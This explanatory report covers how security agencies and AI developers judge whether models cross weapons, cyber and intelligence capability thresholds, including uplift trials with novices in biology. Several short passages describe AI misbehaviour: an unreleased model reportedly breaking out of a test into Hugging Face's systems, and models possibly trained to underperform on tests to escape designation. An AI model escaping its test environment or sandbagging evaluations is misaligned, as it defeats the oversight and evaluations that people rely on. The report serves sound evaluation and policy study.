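# How security agencies judge whether AI has crossed a capability threshold in weapons, cyber and intelligence work

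## What is being judged, and which agencies judge it

Governments and AI developers test new AI models for abilities that could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, break into computers, or do the work of an intelligence service. The results can affect whether a company releases a model, who gets to use it, and whether it may be exported. Much of this depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or a government treats a model differently, for example by testing it further, restricting it or requiring a licence. Governments set up the first bodies for this work in 2023. Most of the public record comes from the United States and Britain, and both keep the most sensitive parts of the work secret.

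If a new model answers hard questions in virology, or finds software flaws that professionals had missed, officials still have to judge whether it changes what an adversary can do. It may not, because the adversary might get the same help from a textbook or an older model, or might fail for lack of materials and hands-on skill, which no chatbot supplies.

### Measuring a change in what people can do

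The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Suppose testers give two groups of beginners the same laboratory task, and 5% succeed without the model while 15% succeed with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or threefold as a ratio.

Two models can match on one of these figures and differ widely on the other, so the ratio alone isn't enough to work out how many more people would succeed. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% also gives a threefold uplift, but among 1,000 people who try, it adds two successes where the first model adds a hundred. A rise from 50% to 60% also adds a hundred, but the ratio is only 1.2.

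The 5% in the example comes from the baseline, which is whatever testers compare the model with, such as internet search, an older model or a freely downloadable one. The baseline is a substitute for the counterfactual, which is what the same actor could have done without this model, and it can be a poor one. If real attackers would have used last year's best downloadable model, using beginners with only a search engine as the baseline makes the new model look more dangerous than it is. The estimate of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow, therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

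Open-weight models pose a special difficulty because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the numbers that fix their behaviour). Nobody can recall the copies, so each strong release raises the baseline for every later model. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

A test also needs a threat model, which specifies the actor, goal and route to harm that the test represents. A lone beginner trying to grow a known pathogen is one threat model, and a state weapons programme with trained staff is another. The same AI model could help the beginner a lot and the state programme hardly at all, so a verdict without a threat model has no clear meaning.

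A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out its best performance. If elicitation is weak, the model gets a low score that a patient adversary could beat. Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the ability to do so. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, can make that ability usable. Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask for a version of the model that does not refuse. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, only the developer can supply that version.

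### The American agencies

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and mission, complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security". According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. The office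 still tests AI systems, but it is now also responsible for supporting the industry's competitiveness.

CAISI cannot require American developers to provide their models, so it works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It does not list the models or results, so the total shows how much testing CAISI has done but little about what the testers found.

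Under such agreements, according to a presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI gets privileged use of models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that its staff may jailbreak the models and probe them for security flaws. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified role that Lutnick described a year earlier. CAISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, and it has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases its weights.

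Meta is not among the five developers. In June 2026 the White House was still pressing it to submit its models for government review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies and did nothing to make the testing public.

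CAISI has few weapons scientists or intelligence officers, so it borrows expertise through a task force it chairs called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The founding members came from four departments in November 2024: the National Security Agency (NSA) from Defense, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from Homeland Security, ten national laboratories from Energy, and the National Institutes of Health from Health and Human Services. They agreed to develop tests together and to run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises, in which people play an adversary who attacks a model's safeguards or uses the model for help. The task force covers areas ranging from radiological, chemical and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's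 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. TRAINS gives agencies such as CISA, which helps civilian departments and infrastructure operators defend their networks, insight into models they have no agreement to test themselves.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a stronger position because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The White House created this designation in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, for models above a classified level of cyber capability. The director consults the head of CISA, among other officials. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, with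 no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have staff with security clearances and take no money from the developers.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American stockpile, is responsible for judging AI's nuclear weapons capabilities. US law keeps weapon design secret, so testing whether a model can reveal these secrets requires examiners with clearances and a restricted answer key. President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 told the NNSA to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks and the NSA to develop classified tests for offensive cyber ability. President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The public text of its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*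 (2026), does not divide the work this way or name the NNSA. Trump directed the Defense and Energy secretaries, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models, possibly with joint red-team exercises. He also told the NSA and the intelligence director to draw up standard test methods, and ordered a classified annex, which may set out the current division of work.

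### How much weight CAISI carries

CAISI has the broadest access of any civilian agency in Washington but little control over what happens next. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 analysis by the news outlet Transformer, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million and notes that neither the federal government nor the companies have any legal duty to heed its findings. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, CAISI appears to have run its own tests only days before, and those tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, but the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House Science Committee considered that month, would do so and raise the agency's budget to $20 million.

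CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Between the two departures, reports emerged that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd raised the matter with two White House officials in a letter released by his office (2026). By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

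The same Associated Press investigation, which also ran as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), found that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also uses a new name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name fits the federal government's wider adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Nearly all of the published evaluations and agreements use the older name, CAISI.

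This leaves outsiders with fewer and fewer results against which to check an official verdict, but it doesn't show that the testing has got worse. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was carrying on with its evaluations much as before, and its technical staff have a strong reputation.

### Britain and the developers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does a similar job with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers. It works in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. UK AISI has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing.

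Transformer also compared the two institutes' visible contributions. OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but credits in company documents are an unreliable count of an agency's findings. CAISI's agreements allow results to be shared in confidence, and some of its work may be classified.

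Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds for their own models and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. Their staff can test a model throughout its training, switch off its safeguards at will, and study how customers use it after release. No government tester has all of this access. But the companies mostly lack the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, or what a particular foreign programme is missing. They also have a financial interest in the result. An agency can correct for some of these problems if the developer gives it access early enough, and to a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

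### From a worded threshold to an action

A judgement of this kind involves a written threshold, evidence, a comparison, a verdict and an action, in that order. Suppose a developer has written that it will restrict any model that at least doubles a beginner's chance of completing the task. In the trial with the beginners, 15% succeeded with the model. That is triple the 5% who succeeded with internet search, so the model has crossed the threshold. Now suppose a third group had used an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 12% of them had succeeded. Against that baseline, the uplift is 3 percentage points, or 1.25-fold, so the new model has not crossed the threshold, even though its performance is the same.

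The verdict does not determine the action either. A company whose model has crossed the threshold might strengthen the safeguards and release it anyway, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. A government might ask for a delay or require an export licence. The people responsible for one step often have no say over the next. CAISI's testers can produce evidence about a model's hacking ability, but the director of the NSA decides whether it is a covered frontier model, and another part of the Commerce Department sets export controls, under pressure from the White House.

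## How a capability threshold is written

Testers can check a model against a threshold only if the wording specifies what to measure. Twelve AI developers had published safety policies with capability thresholds by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each threshold is based on a general worry, for example that a model "significantly helps with biological weapons". No test could refute that claim as worded, because even a textbook helps a little and the claim doesn't define how much help is significant, or for whom.

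*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's skills, money, materials and access as a ladder. Most actors already have some of what they need. A model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies what a particular actor lacks, so a usable threshold has to name both the actor and the harmful outcome.

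### A testable version

Here is one way to rewrite the biological worry so that a trial could confirm or refute it:

> Volunteers with a science degree but no laboratory training work alone for eight weeks on a harmless exercise that stands in for producing a known pathogen. The model crosses the threshold if volunteers who use it succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than volunteers who have only internet search.

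Two reasonable officials could disagree about almost every phrase.

The volunteers represent one type of actor, the lone novice, which suits an official who fears that many more people will gain a dangerous ability. A colleague might prefer to test a trained specialist, who needs less help and is more likely to succeed, or an expert team with its own laboratory. The whole study would have to be redesigned for a state programme, which might mainly gain speed.

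The task is physical laboratory work. Asking for a written plan would be cheaper, but it could lead to the opposite verdict. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using the internet alone. It also cites a laboratory trial in which using a model had no significant effect on finishing the work.

A trial cannot include the harm itself, so officials have to decide how large a harm it represents. Some known pathogens would make a few dozen people ill, and others could start an epidemic. A counterterrorism official might count both kinds toward the threshold, while a pandemic planner might count only the second.

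The amount of help required, 10 percentage points, is a policy choice. An official could pick 5 or 20, use a ratio, or measure something other than success, such as time saved or how easily the work escapes notice.

**Baseline.** As in the earlier example with beginners, adding a strong open-weight model to internet search would make the threshold harder to cross.

The rewritten threshold still doesn't specify how sure the testers must be. Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 50 succeed without it. The difference of 12 percentage points is above the threshold, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 25 points. Given this result, officials would restrict the model if they required proof that it had not crossed the threshold, but not if they required proof that it had.

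OpenAI took the more cautious approach with its Astra model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The wording of the threshold had not changed, but the safeguards started more than three weeks before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion.

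### What the developers have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April and was still the newest edition in September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+*. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* date from April 2025 and have two levels, High and, above it, Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes the High level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

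| Threshold | Actor | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "A well-resourced team" | Designing and deploying a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Best AI models of 2023 |
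| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating "known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not stated | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not stated |
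| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model by itself | Attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new attack strategies from a general goal | None |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | High-impact cyber attacks at severe scale | No generative AI |

The actors overlap less than they seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe novices by their training, and neither means a complete beginner. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google describes its actors by their resources, so a skilled biologist working alone on a small budget would fit its wording but knows more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's novices. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has the most precise actor, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace a specialist whose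 expertise only a few hundred people in the world have.

None of the weapons thresholds gives a number for how much help a model must provide. Anthropic's phrase is "significantly help", OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Google's is "uplift", so if a trial found a gain of 10 percentage points, each company could decide either way on whether its threshold had been crossed. A threshold can include numbers, as Anthropic's does for automated AI research. A model crosses that one if it can replace the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. More generally, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and concedes that one developer's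 view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company does not promise to follow that recommendation if its competitors don't.

The gaps are wider in cyber. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, recounts that the company withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in 2026 because it judged the model's cyber abilities too dangerous. A company can act without a written threshold, but outsiders then have no standard for judging whether it acted too early or too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold is more specific, but "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. When OpenAI explained its verdict on Astra in plainer language, it changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs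 a person's help once a day would fit the second description but might not fit the first.

### Ability, added ability and stand-ins

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, so testers can give the model a target and observe the result without human volunteers or a comparison group. To apply Google's uplift thresholds, which concern how much a model helps people, testers have to estimate what those people would achieve without it.

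A model that can break into hardened systems alone stays above an ability threshold even if a hundred free models can do the same. Those free models could bring it back below a threshold on added ability, but only if the baseline moves to include them. OpenAI has fixed its baseline at 2021 and Anthropic at 2023, while Google excludes generative AI from its baseline altogether. With baselines like these, a threshold on added ability works much like one on ability, because later free releases cannot bring a model back below it.

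Because both types are expensive to test, officials and developers often use stand-ins. One is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which a developer can count without testing the model's behaviour. Rules based on compute assume that bigger training runs produce more capable models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this assumption was weakening as companies turned to models that reason for longer when they answer. American rules have used a cut-off of 10^26 operations, and a model that gets much of its ability from longer reasoning could stay under it.

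Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a good predictor of a model's strength at the end of the first stage. But it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In that stage, developers teach a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking skill.

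Benchmark scores measure the ability in question more directly, but they become less informative as models improve. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the head of an industry body, reports that Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, and that many public cyber benchmarks are nearing the point where leading models all score too high to tell apart. Meserole argues for tests built around realistic threat models instead. Proxies such as benchmark scores are still useful for choosing which models to test, because a mistake at that stage matters less than one in the final verdict.

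### Early-warning levels

Developers test at intervals, and a model that was safely below a threshold at one test may be over it by the next. Safeguards also take time to build. An early-warning level, set below the real threshold, is meant to allow for both delays.

How far the warning level must sit below the real threshold depends on the pace of progress. Rosen and Covino put the doubling time of estimated model performance at four months. Suppose the real threshold is a cyber task that would take a professional 40 hours, testers return every six months, and new safeguards take another two months to put in place. Ability doubles twice in those eight months, so the warning level can be no higher than a 10-hour task. If the doubling time falls to two months, ability doubles four times in the same period, and the warning level has to drop to a 2.5-hour task.

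Google calls its version an alert threshold. According to Rijo, it is set "marginally" below each critical level, and a model that reaches it may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. A small margin is enough only if tests are frequent. If capability doubles every four months, a model at 90% of the critical level would reach it in under three weeks. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

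In April 2026 Google also added tracked capability levels, which are lower than its critical levels because they cover "significant but not severe" harm. Google applies milder safeguards to models that reach them. The tracked level for CBRN weapons is otherwise very similar to the critical one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change. A model that helps with smaller attacks may soon help with larger ones, so crossing a tracked level can also serve as a warning. Google has not defined a tracked level for cyber, so its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two levels separately for CBRN weapons but assesses only the critical level for cyber.

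In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its newest monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires that monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High and not Critical. In effect, an older model has become the warning level. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, which gives a company a reason not to set such a level too low.

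Rosen and Covino propose that the US Director of National Intelligence develop indicators that models are approaching thresholds of national security concern, each linked in advance to a response such as stronger export controls. They also note that existing testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. A model that a company kept for its own use could therefore cross a threshold without the government knowing.

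### Secret and published thresholds

Developers publish their thresholds, but the US government keeps its threshold for covered frontier models classified. There is a reasonable case for secrecy. Adversaries could learn from a published threshold which abilities American officials fear most, and perhaps which defences they doubt. A company that knew the test could also train its model on similar tasks until the score meant little, or train it to do badly on those tasks to escape the designation. Even an honest company might keep its model's abilities just below the threshold.

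The argument against a secret threshold is that outsiders cannot check it or plan for it. If a model is designated as covered, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order gives no public definition of a covered model. There are also no explicit public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A company without access to the classified standard cannot tell whether to schedule a month for government access, and a hospital or power company cannot tell when to prepare for a new class of attack. Secrecy also makes it hard to notice if officials move the threshold to suit a favoured company.

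This dispute would be much smaller if officials separated the wording of a threshold from its test. The risk of training to the test comes mainly from knowing the tasks and the pass mark, so officials could classify those and publish the actor, the type of harm and the baseline. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has been public since 2025, and an attacker seems to learn little from reading that a company worries about unknown flaws in hardened systems. The case for secrecy is stronger where the wording would have to mention a particular weapon design or a weakness in a particular defence.

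Even when a threshold's wording is public, outsiders may be unable to check whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In its own risk reports, Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction. It must also let outside reviewers see nearly everything if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can also request an outside review, though that review may stay private. Crossing only a weapons threshold would not by itself trigger a review.

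The Federation of American Scientists proposes using assessors with security clearances, who could check both the classified American threshold and the judgment of whether AI has crossed it, without publishing either. Companies and infrastructure operators without clearances would still have to plan without knowing the threshold.

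## Controlled trials with novices in biology

An uplift trial can directly measure how much AI models help the kind of novice that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their biological weapons thresholds. The largest public laboratory trial of this kind ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn the main techniques for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of participants with AI models completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Developers have released much stronger models since the trial.

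### How the trial worked

Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so the researchers chose harmless tasks that call on similar skills. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in a dish (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a specified sequence (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. A warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid came before them, and a task in measuring RNA came after. The volunteers received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

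Active Site recruited adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Many therefore knew some biology but had little lab experience, which makes them similar to the people that Anthropic's threshold describes. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. A real attacker would have other motives and might keep going for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

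Before the volunteers started, the team registered its main outcome, the share of each group that would succeed at all three core tasks. A trial with five tasks and dozens of measurements will usually produce a few favourable comparisons by luck, and registering one outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing one of those as the main result afterwards. The team later changed some details. For example, it lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because it had supplied too little material for the original target, but it made this change before the analysts knew who had used AI.

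An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 volunteers to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. This made keener or more able students equally likely to be in either group. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using AI models, so the groups differed in access to the models but not in that training.

The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous questions and answers. The internet group could use search engines, scientific papers and videos, but Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results. Real novices could already download free models, so a group without AI may not have been the fairest control. Four people in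 that group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

The volunteers knew which group they were in, but the scorers did not. Two coordinators who had no part in the analysis collected the samples under coded labels and shuffled those from both groups together. The scorers relied mostly on instrument readings. The main analysis kept all 153 people in their original groups, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding them could have skewed the comparison if the people who remained in one group were more persistent than those who remained in the other.

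The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, provided some of the funding, and developers' employees helped design the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Random assignment, blinded scoring and a registered outcome also make it hard for a sponsor to influence the result.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

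Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result with so few successes. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. On single tasks, where more people succeeded, the AI group did better in four cases out of five, though every confidence interval includes zero:

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
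|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (P = 0.025). But the second comparison excludes people who dropped out, and it is one of several that the team made without correcting for multiple comparisons.

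Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth has passed the first four, so a lead at an early step tends to carry through to the later ones.

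After seeing the results, the team fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks combined. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, but the estimated chance that it helped was about 86%. The estimate for the hard tasks relies on results from the easier ones, which had more successes, so it could be wrong if AI helps much more with one kind of work than with another.

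### What the null result rules out

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few volunteers. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs roughly this many people:

> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the model has no effect.

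Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and a model raises the rate by 15 percentage points to 21.6%. The part in square brackets is 0.231 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so each group needs about 80 people. If the model instead doubles the rate from 6% to 12%, the difference is only 6 points. The part in square brackets is then 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so each group needs about 350 people.

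Active Site used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and so needs fewer people than a two-sided test. Detecting a 15-point jump in the success rate would take about 64 people per group, and detecting a doubling would take about 280. The trial's groups of 76 and 77 were therefore large enough to detect the jump but much too small to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that would raise the internet group's rate to about 12%. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the improvement to be statistically significant.

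The team had expected far more successes. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A trial with 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

The confidence interval is more informative than the P value. It runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain much above 7 points is unlikely. The example threshold given earlier was a gain of at least 10 points, so this result should satisfy even an official who requires proof that the mid-2025 models did not cross it on these tasks.

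An official whose threshold was a doubling of the success rate could not tell from the same data whether a model had crossed it, because the interval, expressed as a ratio, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Only one novice in fifteen succeeded without AI, so a model could double the success rate by adding fewer than 7 percentage points.

These results apply only to the conditions Active Site tested. The volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and did each task as a separate exercise. The roughly 6% who completed the core tasks did not show that they could set up a laboratory and make a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because specialised biology tools or more practised users could produce better results.

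### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Models from the same period helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

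Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, which is still a large gain, somewhat more than threefold.

One of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology labs, such as troubleshooting an experiment. Test-takers must select every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts, who could use the internet but not AI, scored 22.2%. According to METR (2026), o3 on its own had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

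The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people answered the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, and the researchers alternated them between working with AI and without it by a fixed rule instead of at random. The other 47 knew how to program and mostly did one longer task each. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than most novices at getting useful answers. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is rough. These weaknesses could shift the estimate, but they seem unlikely to explain a fivefold gap on the Virology Capabilities Test.

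The models gave no advantage on one set, a long virology design exercise, where participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit. If so, the models helped novices elsewhere largely by finding and digesting the right source. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others.

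### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier laboratory trial looks more favourable to AI than Active Site's, but it involved only ten people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin, over about three days. Five had the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model OpenAI first released in 2024.

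On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers in the AI group succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which had no AI. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group's total was four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the successes it lists add up to two. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift.

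The Los Alamos trial offers useful lessons in choosing tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that very few people should be able to complete a stand-in task without AI, since otherwise there is little room for improvement. They judged their own task too easy. Active Site's task was too hard, and hardly anyone in either group finished it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend splitting the task into segments and having volunteers attempt every segment, even if they fail an earlier one. At Active Site, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could go on to virus production, so the trial collected less evidence about virus production.

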